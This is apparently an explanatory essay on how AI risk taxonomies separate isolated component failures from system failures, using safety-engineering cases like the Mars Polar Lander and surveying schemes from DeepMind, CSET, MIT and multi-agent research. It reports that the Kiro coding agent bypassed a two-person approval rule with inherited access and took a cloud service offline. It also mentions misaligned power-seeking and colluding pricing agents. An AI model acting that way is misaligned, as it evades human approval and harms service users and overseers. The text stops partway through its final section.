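# Isolated failures and system failures in AI risk taxonomies

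## What counts as a component failure and what counts as a system failure

An AI risk taxonomy is a scheme for sorting the harms that AI may cause, often by their source or by how they come about. Many harms are easy to classify because one part of a system broke, as when a model gives a wrong answer, a filter lets through something it should have stopped, or an operator presses the wrong key. An isolated failure is a harm that an investigator can trace to one component that departed from its specification while the rest behaved as expected. A system failure is a harm that no single component's behaviour explains, because it depends on how the components interact. Safety engineers encountered this difference in aircraft, power stations and spacecraft long before anyone applied it to AI, and most of the vocabulary comes from their field.

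A standard example of a system failure is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost on 3 December 1999 as it descended to the surface. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, uses it in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) to argue that a spacecraft can crash even when none of its parts has failed.

### The Mars Polar Lander

The accepted reconstruction of the Mars Polar Lander's loss comes from *Mars Polar Lander/Deep Space 2 Loss*, a March 2000 report by the Special Review Board of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Each of the lander's three legs carried a magnetic sensor that switched on when the leg touched the ground. As soon as one leg signalled contact, the flight software would cut the descent engines. The engines had to be off within 50 milliseconds of touchdown or the lander might tip over. The legs unfolded earlier, at a height of about 1,500 metres, and the jolt briefly switched the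 sensors on. In ground tests this false signal lasted between 5 and 33 milliseconds on average.

The software read each sensor every 10 milliseconds and counted two positive readings in a row as a touchdown. A false signal of 20 milliseconds or more always registered, and one of 10 to 20 milliseconds sometimes did. The software began these readings long before they were needed, because engineers on other missions had learned to avoid sudden changes in the processor's load. It stored a registered touchdown in a variable and never cleared it. About a minute after the legs unfolded, the radar triggered the last phase of the landing at 40 metres, and the software checked each sensor for faults by looking at its current readings. The legs had stopped shaking by then, so the sensors passed. Because the stored touchdown was still in memory, the software cut the engines, and the lander hit the surface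 at roughly 20 metres per second.

Engineers later unfolded the legs of a similar lander twice in a cold vacuum chamber, and both times at least one leg produced a signal long enough to shut the engines down. The tests are strong evidence that the design could cause an early shutdown, but weaker evidence that one happened in flight, because the spacecraft sent no data during its descent. The Board called the case for early shutdown compelling but could not rule out other causes, according to SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*.

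In this account, a component is any part of a system that someone can specify and check separately. On the lander, the sensors and the software are components. In an AI product, the components include the model, its filters and tools, the human reviewers and the procedures they follow. A specification states what a component should do and under what conditions. A component fails when it does not perform its specified function, and a failure mode is one way of failing, such as a sensor sticking in the "on" position. Leveson adds the example of a driver who brakes too late and hits the car in front. Nobody would say that the brakes failed, because they were not designed to stop a car in that distance.

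A hazard is a state of the whole system that can lead to a loss, in this case a lander 40 metres up with its engines off. Components interact when the output of one changes what another does. Coupling is how directly and quickly a change in one component affects the others. The lander's components were tightly coupled because one stored signal was enough to stop the engines, no second instrument checked the signal, and there was no time for a person to step in.

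A reliable component does not guarantee a safe system. Reliability is the probability that a component meets its specification over a given time and under given conditions. Leveson defines safety as the absence of accidents, meaning unplanned and unacceptable losses. A chemical plant can make its product without interruption while leaking poison into the neighbourhood. A machine that shuts itself down at the slightest fault is unreliable but may be quite safe. Operators have prevented accidents by ignoring their procedures, and following procedures contributed to the serious 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear plant. Making a component more reliable can also reduce safety. A stronger tank bursts less often, but it bursts at a higher pressure and does more damage. A content filter that blocks every item on its list is perfectly reliable in this sense, however much harm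 comes from items missing from the list.

Leveson concludes that the lander's legs and its software both performed as their requirements specified. The software met its own specification but violated the requirements for the spacecraft, which barred any use of touchdown data above 40 metres (originally 12). That rule was lost when engineers carried the spacecraft's requirements over into the software specification.

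### Examining failures one at a time

Engineers who want to find dangerous parts before an accident often use failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). The US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980) sets out a detailed version. The analyst first defines the system's purpose, the conditions in which people will use it, and what would count as a failure. The analyst then draws block diagrams to show how the system's items depend on one another, and fills in a worksheet with one row for each way each item can fail.

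A row begins with an identification number, the item and its function. The analyst then enters the failure mode, its probable causes, and the phase of the mission in which the failure occurs. The next entries describe the consequences for the item itself, for the assembly it belongs to, and for the whole system. The analyst also records how an operator would notice the failure and what could compensate for it, and places the worst possible outcome in one of four categories, from minor (an unscheduled repair) to catastrophic (a death or the loss of the weapon system). A checklist helps the analyst fill in the failure mode by listing typical conditions, including premature operation, intermittent operation, failure to start or stop on time, and lost or degraded output.

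The following two rows for one of the lander's leg sensors are simplified illustrations. The effects listed come from the Board's description of the software.

| Item and function | Failure mode | Effect on the sensor | Effect on the landing software | Effect on the lander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg sensor: signals contact with the ground | Stuck on | Constant touchdown signal | At 40 metres, marks the sensor as bad and ignores it | Lands normally on the signals from the other legs |
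| Leg sensor: signals contact with the ground | Stuck off | No signal at touchdown | Waits for the next leg | Engines stop when the second leg touches down |

Neither row describes a failure that leads to a crash. The engineers had tested the stuck-on case, and the software rejected the sensor and the engines stopped at the true touchdown. The JPL Special Review Board noted that this result gave the team some confidence in the design. No row obviously covers the event that probably destroyed the lander, a false signal from a sensor when the legs unfolded. Sensors of this type characteristically give such a signal, so the sensor was behaving normally. An analyst could still have entered the signal under "premature operation" and followed it into the code, but the 1980 procedure does not apply to software.

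The method also assumes that an analyst can examine failures one at a time, treating each as the only failure in the system while tracing its effects. This is partly because there are so many combinations. A system with 1,000 failure modes needs 1,000 rows, but it has 499,500 pairs of failure modes and more than 166 million sets of three. The Department of Defense allowed some exceptions. If operators would not notice a failure, the analyst adds a second one and examines the two together. For a backup, the analyst includes the failure that made the backup necessary. The worksheet should also identify multiple failures that could end in catastrophe. Even with these exceptions, every row begins with something that has failed.

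Leveson considers FMEA inappropriate for safety analysis, and considers fault trees (diagrams that derive an unwanted event from combinations of failures) inadequate if they include only component failures. The lander case doesn't justify rejecting FMEA entirely. FMEA is a good way to find a part whose failure alone would bring down the system, and AI products have such parts too, but it is a poor way to find harms that occur when every part works. For that reason, Leveson's own method, system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), starts from unsafe control actions.

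### Failures that combine, and harm with no failed part

The sociologist Charles Perrow had earlier distinguished component failure accidents from system accidents, in work that began with the accident at Three Mile Island and led to a book in 1984. Psych Safety's *Normal Accidents* summarizes his criterion as whether the designers had anticipated how the failures would interact. In a component failure accident, the damage spreads along a path the designers knew about. In a system accident, several failures, each perhaps trivial and each with a backup, interact in a way nobody foresaw.

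Interactive complexity and tight coupling determine how prone a system is to such accidents. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, describe interactive complexity as the potential for unplanned and unexpected interactions among components, in sequences that operators cannot see or cannot immediately understand. Tight coupling means that the parts depend on one another so closely that a change in one rapidly affects the rest. Complexity keeps operators from understanding what is happening, and tight coupling deprives them of the time to work it out. A system can have one without the other. PSNet's *Normal Accidents* suggests that many health care organisations are complex in Perrow's sense but only hospitals are also tightly coupled, because some processes, once begun, must finish within a certain time. Air traffic controllers deliberately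 keep coupling loose by dividing the sky into sectors, limiting what passes between them and leaving enough space between aircraft to correct a mistake.

Perrow held that accidents are inevitable in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. Dulac and colleagues reply that the only engineering remedy he considered was redundancy, which does add complexity. In 1966, for example, a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature in the Fermi reactor in Michigan broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. But designers can also remove a hazard, simplify the design or loosen the coupling. The reply seems right, because complexity and coupling result from choices that designers make, often for efficiency, and they can make some of them differently. Perrow's classification still holds even if accidents are not inevitable.

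Leveson calls a loss like the lander's a component interaction accident, which arises from interactions among components and may happen without any of them failing. The opposite category, the component failure accident, includes accidents with multiple and cascading failures. Perrow and Leveson therefore use similar terms but divide accidents differently.

| What happened | Perrow's term | Leveson's term |
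|---|---|---|
| One component failed | Component failure accident | Component failure accident |
| Several failed, along a path the designers had foreseen | Component failure accident | Component failure accident |
| Several failed and interacted in a way nobody foresaw | System accident | Usually a component failure accident |
| No component failed | No term; his cases start from failures | Component interaction accident |

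The word "usually" is needed because Leveson writes that interaction accidents may involve no failures, which leaves some room for mixed cases. Perrow's distinction depends on what the designers know. Once an investigation has published an unforeseen interaction, a repeat of the same accident is no longer a surprise, so by his criterion the repeat belongs to a different category, even though the machinery behaves exactly as before.

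A system failure occurs when several components fail and together cause harm, or when harm occurs even though no component fails. As an example of the first case, suppose a shop's AI model invents a refund and the employee who should check refunds skips the check. Both components failed, and the shop would have kept its money if either had worked. In the second case, a filter might pass every refund request with a valid order number, and a payment tool might pay every request the filter passes. A customer who asks twice then gets paid twice. Both components met their specifications, but nobody had given either one the job of checking for earlier refunds.

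The two cases call for different repairs. Where several parts have to fail together, making any of them more reliable lowers the chance of harm. The benefit is smaller if the parts share a weakness, because they can then all fail for the same reason, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Where no part fails, making the parts more reliable doesn't help, since a payment tool that never misses a request will still make the double payment every time.

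Real accidents are often harder to classify than invented ones. The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized after leaving the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open, killing 193 people. The loading ramp could not reach one of the decks, so the crew had filled the forward ballast tanks to lower the bow. The assistant boatswain, who was supposed to close the doors, was asleep in his cabin. The first officer, who normally stayed on deck to make sure they were closed, had gone back to the wheelhouse to keep the ship on schedule, and the captain had no indicator light to show whether they were open. The car deck had no dividing walls, so water ran to one side as the ship turned. Leveson, drawing on an analysis by the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, concludes that the people who made decisions about ship design, harbour design, cargo and schedules each worked "reliably" with the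 information they had.

That reading fits the managers better than the crew. The man who slept through his task did not meet his specification on any ordinary understanding. The first officer's case is less clear because leaving early was common practice. He failed if the rule was his specification, but not if common practice was.

Under the but-for test, something is a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. The ferry's open doors pass this test. A sister ship had once made the same crossing safely with its doors open, so the ferry's speed, the shallow water and the undivided car deck may pass it too.

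### The choice of boundary

Peter Ladkin, drawing on aviation accidents, argues that whether a failure counts as a component failure or an interaction failure depends on how the analyst divides the system into subsystems. The commentary *Perrow's 'System Accidents'* adds that the interface between two parts can itself count as a part. An analyst who treats it as one can classify any harmful interaction as the failure of one component, provided that someone has specified what the interface should do. The division is also flexible in FMEA, where the Department of Defense has analysts treat a replaceable module first as a system with its own failures and then as a single item in a larger system.

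The lander shows how much the choice matters, because it supports three different verdicts:

- If the boundary encloses the spacecraft and each part answers to its own specification, no part failed.
- If the software answers to the requirements for the whole spacecraft, it failed, and the loss looks like an isolated failure. The JPL Special Review Board, which writes of "software errors", leans this way.
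- If the boundary takes in the project's staff and procedures, several components failed together. Someone dropped a requirement. The software review of June 1997 went ahead without the engineer responsible for the sensors, two weeks after a test had revealed the false signal. A wiring error spoiled a leg test on the assembled spacecraft in June 1998, and the team corrected the wiring but never repeated the test.

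All three are consistent with the facts, but each leaves different things outside the boundary and so suggests a different repair, whether to the design, the code or the way the project worked.

In AI, the boundary is usually drawn around the model, the product, the organisation or society. Imagine a lender that uses a language model to summarise loan applications. The model's specification limits each summary to one page, so summaries of long files leave out the proof of income. Reviewers follow a procedure that requires them to reject any application whose summary lacks proof of income, so people with long files are refused loans.

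An analyst who looks only at the model finds nothing wrong, since every summary fits on its page. At the level of the product, the summaries and the review procedure each meet their specifications but cause harm together, so this is a system failure with no failed component. The lender's management sees the whole product as one component among many. The product has broken the rule that the lender must judge applicants on their documents, so at this level the same rejections count as an isolated failure. At the level of society, the classification can change again. If many lenders buy the product because it is cheap, one that goes back to reading whole files will have higher costs than its competitors, and the practice will continue at the others. This is a structural risk, meaning a risk of harm from the dynamics among several people, organisations or AI systems that changing any one of them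 would not remove.

The boundary also affects who answers for the harm. The encyclopedia entry *Normal Accidents* describes how an oil rig's drilling drained Lake Peigneur in Louisiana into a mine beneath it. The operators had understood none of the connections between rig, lake and mine, and afterwards each party blamed the others. Each could draw a boundary around its own operation and find the fault outside it. No boundary is correct for every purpose, but others can check a claim that "the model failed" or "the system failed" only if the person making it states the boundary and the specification.

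The EU AI Act defines "systemic risk" by how large the effects are and how far they spread, and does not require components to interact harmfully. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines it as a risk that is specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models, has a significant impact on the Union market because of their reach or their negative effects on such things as public health, safety or fundamental rights, and "can be propagated at scale across the value chain". A single flaw in one widely used model could therefore be both a systemic risk and an isolated failure if thousands of products inherit it. Two small firms whose ordering software drives both into buying stock they cannot sell would suffer a system failure, but one far too small to be a systemic risk under the Act. The same article does mention interaction in its definition of "reasonably foreseeable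 misuse", which includes unintended uses that may result from interaction with other AI systems.

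## How AI risk taxonomies sort harms that have no single failing part

An analyst classifies a harm under a risk taxonomy by answering a question about it, and that question largely determines where the analyst draws the system's boundary. Depending on the taxonomy, the question may be who could have prevented the harm, what event triggered it, which entity acted and with what intent, or which connection between parts broke. A harm with no failing part may be easy to place under one of these questions and impossible to place under another. Few of these taxonomies were designed to separate isolated failures from system failures. Most were meant to help choose remedies or organise a scattered literature, so the lack of a place for system failures is not always a flaw.

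### Who could have prevented the harm

Discussions of AI risk used to divide it into misuse and accidents. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) describe misuse as the unethical use of AI, most clearly by people with malicious motives, and accidents as harm from AI systems that behave in unintended ways. Both categories draw attention to the last step before the harm and to one actor who might have behaved differently, for example if a criminal had had less access to the technology or an engineer had been more patient.

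Zwetsloot and Dafoe add a third perspective, which they call structural. It assumes that in many situations the level of risk would stay much the same if any one actor behaved differently. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving. Their historical example is the European railways before the First World War, which ran as intended and which nobody misused. Interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, and on one prominent reading, which historians still debate, this helped to start and widen the war.

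AI can change the situation people make decisions in. If better data processing let one state track another's hidden missiles and submarines, both might feel pressure to strike early in a crisis, even if no AI system took part in the fighting. Existing pressures can also shape how people build AI. When one of Uber's self-driving cars killed someone in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators then found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They were also trying to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit.

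Leaving the brake on would have prevented the Uber crash. But another engineer under the same pressure might also have switched it off, so replacing one person might have changed the level of risk very little. The first claim is about an event and the second is about a probability, so both can be true. Zwetsloot and Dafoe write about levels of risk and offer structure as a complement to misuse and accident, so they don't need to assign the crash to just one of the three. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post written with the researcher Jess Whittlestone, treats structure as a perspective first and a category second, and describes the crash as both an accident and a harm with structural causes. If any risk can be examined for its structural causes, it makes little sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural.

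Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) divides AI risk into four areas: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. Misuse occurs when a user instructs an AI system to cause harm against the developer's intent. Misalignment occurs when the system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent, and a mistake is a harm that the system causes without realising it. Structural risks are harms "arising from multi-agent dynamics involving multiple people, organizations, or AI systems". They include only harms that "would not have been prevented simply by changing one person's behaviour", or by changing "one system's alignment, or one system's safety controls".

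This condition is a counterfactual test. Suppose a market crashes whenever at least *k* funds sell on the same day, and *n* funds sell. If *n* equals *k*, any one of them could have prevented the crash by not selling, but if *n* is larger than *k*, no single fund could have. The table applies the test to two such crashes and to the earlier refund and loan examples.

| Case | Could one change have prevented the harm? | Structural risk under the definition? |
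|---|---|---|
| A shop's model invents a refund and an employee skips the check | Yes, a correct model or a completed check | No |
| A filter and a payment tool, each working as specified, pay a refund twice | Yes, a search for earlier refunds in either one | No |
| Three funds sell, and three are enough to crash the market | Yes, any one fund could have held on | No |
| Four funds sell, and three are enough to crash the market | No | Yes |
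| Competing lenders all use a cheap product that rejects sound applications | No, the practice would continue at the others | Yes |

In the first row, two components have to fail together. Perrow would call this a system accident if nobody had foreseen the combination, but it falls outside DeepMind's definition because changing either component prevents the harm. The crashes with three and four sellers are classified differently, although they have the same mechanism and differ only in the number of sellers.

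The double refund is a system failure in which no component failed, yet a change to one system's safety controls would have prevented it. Structural risk covers only harms that no single party could have prevented alone, so it excludes the double refund and is much narrower than system failure. The double refund does not clearly fit the other three areas either. Nobody intended it, and if the filter and the payment tool are ordinary software, no AI system made a mistake. Shah and colleagues, who grouped risks by the kind of measure that might reduce them, state that the four areas are neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive. They also place structural risks outside the scope of their work.

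When one of the components is an AI model, an analyst who follows the DeepMind scheme will probably classify the harm as a mistake. Shah and colleagues separate mistakes from misalignment by asking whether the harm comes from the system and its training or from outside circumstances. One of their examples of a mistake is an AI agent that runs a power grid and burns out a transmission line because it does not know the line needs maintenance. Another is a system that jokes about death because nobody has told it that the user is at a funeral. The grid agent may have acted sensibly on the information it had, while the maintenance record sat in a database that nobody had connected to it. In that case the outage came from the missing connection, and a better model with the same information might have burned out the same line, although the word "mistake" suggests an isolated failure of the AI.

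In the DeepMind paper's overview diagram, structural risks are instead harms "where no single agent is at fault". Being at fault is different from being able to prevent the harm. If all four funds had broken a limit on how much they could sell, each would be at fault, although none could have prevented the crash alone. Perhaps nobody was at fault for the double refund, although one change would have prevented it. Rohin Shah, the paper's first-named author, had leaned towards the fault reading in the comments on Krueger (2023), *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*. He wrote that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and blame Boeing for them, whereas "structural" suggested to him that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. Analysts who use the category should say which reading they mean, because the two include different cases.

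### What set the harm off

An analyst can instead start from harms that have already happened and trace how they came about. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), does this using the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit collection of reported harms and near misses. Hoffmann follows what she calls the chain of harm, the series of events between an AI system's deployment and its outcome, and requires a direct link between the system's behaviour and the harm. She derived six mechanisms from more than 200 incidents.

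Three of the mechanisms involve an intention to harm. In harm by design, the developer builds a system for a harmful purpose, such as an app that creates fake nude images of real people. In misuse, a user uses a system to cause harm against its developer's intentions. In the third, an attack makes an AI system behave harmfully or fail to act. The unintentional mechanisms are AI failures (errors, malfunctions or bias), failures of human oversight, and integration harm, which Hoffmann defines as "harm resulting as an unintended consequence of deployment in a given context".

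Integration harm is the closest of the six to what Leveson calls a component interaction accident. The AI system works as intended, nobody built it to do damage, and nobody is attacking or misusing it. One of Hoffmann's examples is ShotSpotter, a gunfire detection system that the Chicago police introduced in 2016. A 2024 evaluation found that it led to about 70 dispatches a day over the next six years, twice the previous number. With officers busy on these dispatches, the police took longer to send someone to emergency calls and to reach the scene, and they were less likely to arrest the offender. A perfectly accurate detector could have had the same effect, because the harm depends on how many officers are available. Another example is a Starbucks scheduling tool that matched shifts to the expected number of customers. It did what the company wanted, but workers' schedules changed constantly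 at short notice and they could not count on a steady income.

Hoffmann describes failures of human oversight as failures of human-machine teams, so this category also concerns an interaction. In one case, the testing organisation ETS used voice recognition to find candidates who had sent someone else to take an English test. The software flagged 97% of the recordings as suspicious. Two members of staff had to agree to invalidate a result, and despite the absurdly high rate of flags, reviewers invalidated more than half of the flagged tests. The British government then cancelled visas based on these decisions. Either better software or more sceptical reviewers would have prevented most of this harm. Hoffmann's scheme includes this pattern of two joint failures, which DeepMind's definition of structural risk leaves out.

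The scheme has no mechanism for harm that arises between two AI systems. An analyst could call it integration harm by treating one system as the context in which the other operates, but would then have to choose which system is the context. Requiring a direct link also makes distant effects hard to include. If AI makes a nuclear crisis more dangerous by exposing submarines, several decisions may separate what the AI system did from the eventual harm.

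Hoffmann then checked the mechanisms against a random sample of 200 incidents. She had not chosen the original incidents at random, and the database had grown by more than half since she began in 2023. She linked 89 of the 200 to AI failures. In another 48 she could not decide between harm by design and misuse, because outsiders seldom know whether an offender built a harmful model or misused an existing one. The counts do not add up to 200 because several mechanisms can contribute to one incident. Hoffmann notes that people often attack a system in order to misuse it, and that poor model performance often coincides with poor oversight.

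The check suggests that the six mechanisms can cover a wide range of incidents. It is weaker evidence that different people would sort the incidents in the same way, because Hoffmann's description of her method includes no measure of agreement between coders. The 89 AI failures also don't show that isolated failures cause nearly half of all AI harm. An incident counted as an AI failure may also be counted as an oversight failure. The database relies on journalists, who prefer striking stories, so Hoffmann expects it to underrepresent integration harm. Some harms, such as the effect on education of overreliance on AI, rarely occur as separate incidents.

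The boundary between integration harm and harm by design is also uncertain, because some developers foresee a harm and go ahead anyway, and classifying these cases requires knowing what they intended. Hoffmann assumes the harm was unintentional when she lacks evidence. This is fair to the developers, but some cases of "integration harm" may involve a company that knew the likely result and accepted it.

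### Which entity acted, with what intent and when

For *The AI Risk Repository*, a third group of researchers (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) searched for existing taxonomies and combined their contents into one database at MIT. The March 2025 edition contains 1,612 risks from 65 documents. For each risk, coders recorded which entity the original document presents as the main cause, whether the outcome was an expected result of pursuing a goal, and whether the risk arises before or after deployment. The researchers adapted this "causal taxonomy" from a 2016 scheme by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy.

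| Variable | Share of coded risks |
|---|---|
| Entity | Human 39%, AI 41%, other 20% |
| Intent | Intentional 34%, unintentional 35%, other 31% |
| Timing | Before deployment 13%, after deployment 62%, other 25% |

The coders could place 1,390 of the 1,612 risks in this scheme. Another 135 came with too little information to classify, and the coders discarded 87 that did not fit the project's definition of a risk. The most common combination, at 18%, was risks that humans cause intentionally after deployment, which is roughly the old category of misuse. Risks that AI causes unintentionally after deployment, roughly the old category of accident, came second at 15%.

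A system failure is hard to code because the entity variable records only one main cause. In the case of the lender with one-page summaries, a person set the page limit, a model left out the proof of income, and another person rejected the application. The coder has to pick a human or the AI as the main cause, or choose "other". Timing is also hard to code, because the lender may have set the page limit before deployment, while the harm came afterwards.

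The 20% of risks with "other" as their entity are too mixed to serve as a rough count of system failures. They include risks whose cause is neither human nor AI and risks whose cause is ambiguous. Slattery and colleagues give the example of a complex software toolchain that could threaten a model, since either humans or AI systems might exploit it. A risk that needs a human and an AI to act together could also be coded as "other", but for a different reason. The coders also recorded each risk as its original authors presented it, without interpretation, so the percentages describe how people write about AI risks. If an author blames "the AI" for a harm that came from an interaction, that risk adds to the AI share.

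Harmful interactions have a clearer place in the repository's other scheme, the domain taxonomy, which has seven domains and 24 subdomains. One subdomain, "multi-agent risks", covers harm from agents' incentives, which can lead to conflict or collusion, and harm from the structure of multi-agent systems, such as cascading failures, selection pressures, new security weaknesses and a lack of shared information or trust. It accounts for 3% of the risks and appears in only 5% of the documents, about three of the 65. These low shares may only mean that few authors had written about the subject by early 2025.

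The repository lists competition between developers as a separate subdomain of socioeconomic and environmental harms, and multi-agent risks under the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems. It therefore separates a race in which companies neglect safety from a cascade among trading agents, although no single participant's behaviour explains either. Anyone collecting the system failures would have to search several domains and judge each entry individually.

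Slattery and colleagues created two taxonomies because the literature mixes causes with effects. Some of the schemes they found described when or why risks arise, with categories such as "diffusion of responsibility". Others listed particular hazards or harms, such as "noisy training data" or "misuse". The broad categories did not map onto the narrow ones, so the team separated them. Only eight of the 65 documents explicitly defined risk, and their definitions differed. One describes risk as the impact of uncertainty on objectives, while Gipiškis and colleagues (2024) define it as the combination of a harm's probability and severity. This second definition does not include how the harm comes about.

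Mixing causes and outcomes is a particular problem for system failures, because "system failure" describes how a harm came about, not what the harm was. If several agents repeat a false rumour to one another until many people believe it, the outcome is misinformation and the cause is an interaction among agents. When both are alternatives in one list, a coder who chooses "misinformation" does not record the interaction. Separate taxonomies allow the coder to record both, but the repository does not separate them completely, since its domain taxonomy lists both "false or misleading information" and "multi-agent risks". Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) make the related point in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* that errors, harms, risks and functionality failures are not interchangeable units for counting. One bad connection between two components can harm people in several ways, so accurate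 counts of harms and breakdowns can differ.

### Which connection broke

Engineers who build AI products from several parts can look more narrowly for the connection where the trouble began. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) does this for language-model agents that work on a task together. Its Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) sorts 14 failure modes into three groups: system design, misalignment between agents, and checking of the finished task. "Misalignment" here means that agents fail to work together properly, whereas in the DeepMind paper it means that a system knowingly goes against its developer's intent.

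*Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) reports that the evidence for MAST consists of more than 1,600 annotated records of runs on seven software frameworks. The annotators reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. This strongly supports the claim that different people can apply the categories consistently. But the records show how agents carried out tasks, so MAST classifies breakdowns in the work and does not record whether anyone was harmed. Wang and colleagues add that it covers coordination among agents but not between agents and people.

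Paul and Nandy's taxonomy covers what they call compound AI systems, which combine models with other software such as search tools and databases. They sorted 150 incident reports into 23 failure modes and five categories by the boundary between components where each failure began.

| Category | Incidents | Example of a failure mode |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval (finding documents for the model to use) | 38 | The search index goes out of date |
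| Generation (writing the answer) | 31 | The model invents facts when given irrelevant documents |
| Tools (outside software that the system calls) | 29 | A slow tool holds up everything that waits for it |
| Orchestration (deciding which part acts next) | 28 | The system retries a failed step endlessly |
| Integration (passing data between parts) | 24 | Two parts expect different types of data |

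One of the retrieval incidents shows what such a scheme can find. Many search systems use a model called an encoder to turn documents and queries into lists of numbers, then look for documents whose numbers are close to those of the query. A scheduled job rebuilt a company's document index with a new encoder, but nobody updated the encoder for the queries, so distances between the two sets of numbers no longer meant much. The search tool kept returning the usual number of documents, and the language model wrote fluent answers from irrelevant material for nine days, until a user complained. Either encoder would have worked well with a matching one, so the fault was in the combination.

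Paul and Nandy set out to classify boundaries, but their category names, "retrieval failure", "generation failure" and "tool failure", sound like failures of single components. They file each failure where it began, which depends on how far back the coder looks. They report that generation failures often stem from poor retrieval, yet they classify "hallucination under noisy context", in which a model invents facts after receiving irrelevant documents, as a generation failure. A stricter coder might move many of these incidents to retrieval, which would change the totals even though the facts were the same.

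Their data are also hard to check. Of the 150 incidents, 97 come from public records of 12 open-source projects, mostly connected to two popular frameworks, and the other 53 are anonymised reports from a small number of companies. The two coders reached a kappa of 0.84, but only after two rounds of reconciliation, so the figure probably overstates how well they would have agreed independently. Each incident also needed a documented root cause, which excludes cases that nobody managed to explain, and these may well include some of the most complex interactions.

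At least one incident cannot have happened quite as described. A confidence threshold supposedly changed from 0.85 to 0.85000000000000001 when passed between Python and TypeScript programs, then failed a test for exact equality. Both languages normally store such numbers in a 64-bit format that represents these two values identically, so the test would have passed. A misprint could explain the discrepancy, but readers cannot tell without the original reports. The discrepancy does not discredit the other incidents. The categories are useful as a checklist of where to look for failures, but the percentages are poor evidence of how often each kind occurs.

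Wang and colleagues examine the connection between an agent and the people who use or encounter it, which MAST leaves out. They collected 695 incidents from two public databases and derived 12 failure modes. They arranged these in three stages, by whether the interaction broke down while under way, when something had gone wrong, or over time. They also coded whether the user took part in each of the agent's contributions or let it proceed alone. All 12 modes appeared at both levels of autonomy. What a person could know, see, stop or undo depended critically on the agent's setup, and the same model on the same task could fail differently under different settings.

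One case concerns Kiro, an Amazon coding agent that was supposed to fix a bug. It inherited an engineer's elevated access rights, bypassed a rule that two people must approve such changes, and took a cloud service offline in mainland China for about 13 hours. A description of the model alone would omit the inherited access rights. Whether any component failed depends on whether Kiro's instructions included the two-person rule. If they did, the agent failed to follow them. If the rule was only a procedure for human engineers, the harm came from giving an engineer's access to an agent that the procedure didn't cover.

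Wang and colleagues tested their collection by checking a random sample of 280 of the 2,775 records that their search had passed over. They found 23 relevant incidents, all of which fitted the existing modes. This supports the claim that the list of modes is fairly complete for the kinds of incidents that reach public databases. The collection itself is incomplete, since at the same rate the search would have missed roughly 230 relevant incidents, compared with the 695 it found.

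All three schemes work best when there is a connection that someone can inspect. The double refund is harder to place because the system never included the missing check, so no link between the filter and the record of earlier refunds broke. Competing lenders are even harder to place because they may exchange no data and affect one another only through prices and customers. An engineer inspecting their products' interfaces would then find nothing wrong.

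### Catastrophic risks from interacting systems

*Clarifying AI X-Risk* (Kenton et al., 2022) makes a similar distinction for catastrophes, separating those that arise from the interaction of several systems from those that arise from misaligned power-seeking, in which an AI system gathers power for goals that people did not intend. A catastrophe caused by one power-seeking system would resemble an isolated failure, because that system's misalignment would explain the outcome. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) focuses on harms that arise among several agents and sorts them by the agents' incentives. Agents with a common goal may fail to coordinate, agents with different goals may come into conflict, and some agents may cooperate when people do not want them to, as when pricing systems collude against customers.

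In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025), written at the Fraunhofer research institute FOKUS in Berlin, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov count a risk as systemic only if it emerges from interaction and has a large effect. They call behaviour emergent if it arises through the interaction of a system's components and "cannot be deduced or explained from the behavior of the single components". The effect must be significant impairment of a large part of a system that combines people and technology, or serious damage to social values, assets or goods. The double refund would be too small to qualify, and a blackout caused by one faulty control program would not count because a single component explains it.

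Darius and colleagues classify emergence with an existing scheme by Jochen Fromm, which is based on feedback between the whole system and its parts. They see the greatest danger in loops where feedback only reinforces a change or only suppresses it. For example, false facts generated by language models appear on the web, developers train new models on those pages, and the new models generate still more. Darius and colleagues also looked for harmful patterns, such as trading agents that all follow one another, in two imagined settings, a smart electricity grid and a welfare system. Such scenarios can show that a pattern is possible and how it might develop, but not how likely it is.

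An analyst who focuses on feedback can also overlook simpler interactions. On the Mars Polar Lander, the signal went one way, from the leg sensors to the software to the engines. The mismatched search index likewise passed poor documents to the language model without any loop. The phrase "cannot be deduced" raises the same difficulty as Perrow's criterion of surprise. Once the review board had studied the lander's sensors and software, it could deduce the early shutdown from them. On a strict reading, the shutdown was therefore not emergent, although no one had predicted it from either component alone.

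### Whether every system failure is a design failure

A sceptical engineer might say that none of these categories is necessary. Somebody could have designed the refund system to check for earlier payments, so the double refund was a design failure and the designer was the part that failed. If the harm arises among several companies, the engineer can call it a coordination failure or, in the MIT repository's terms, a governance failure. On this view, investigators who blame a system failure have stopped looking before they found the person responsible.

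The term "design failure" largely fits the Mars Polar Lander case, because engineers left a known requirement out when they wrote the software specification. Engineers could guard against similar failures by checking that every spacecraft requirement reaches the software that has to satisfy it.

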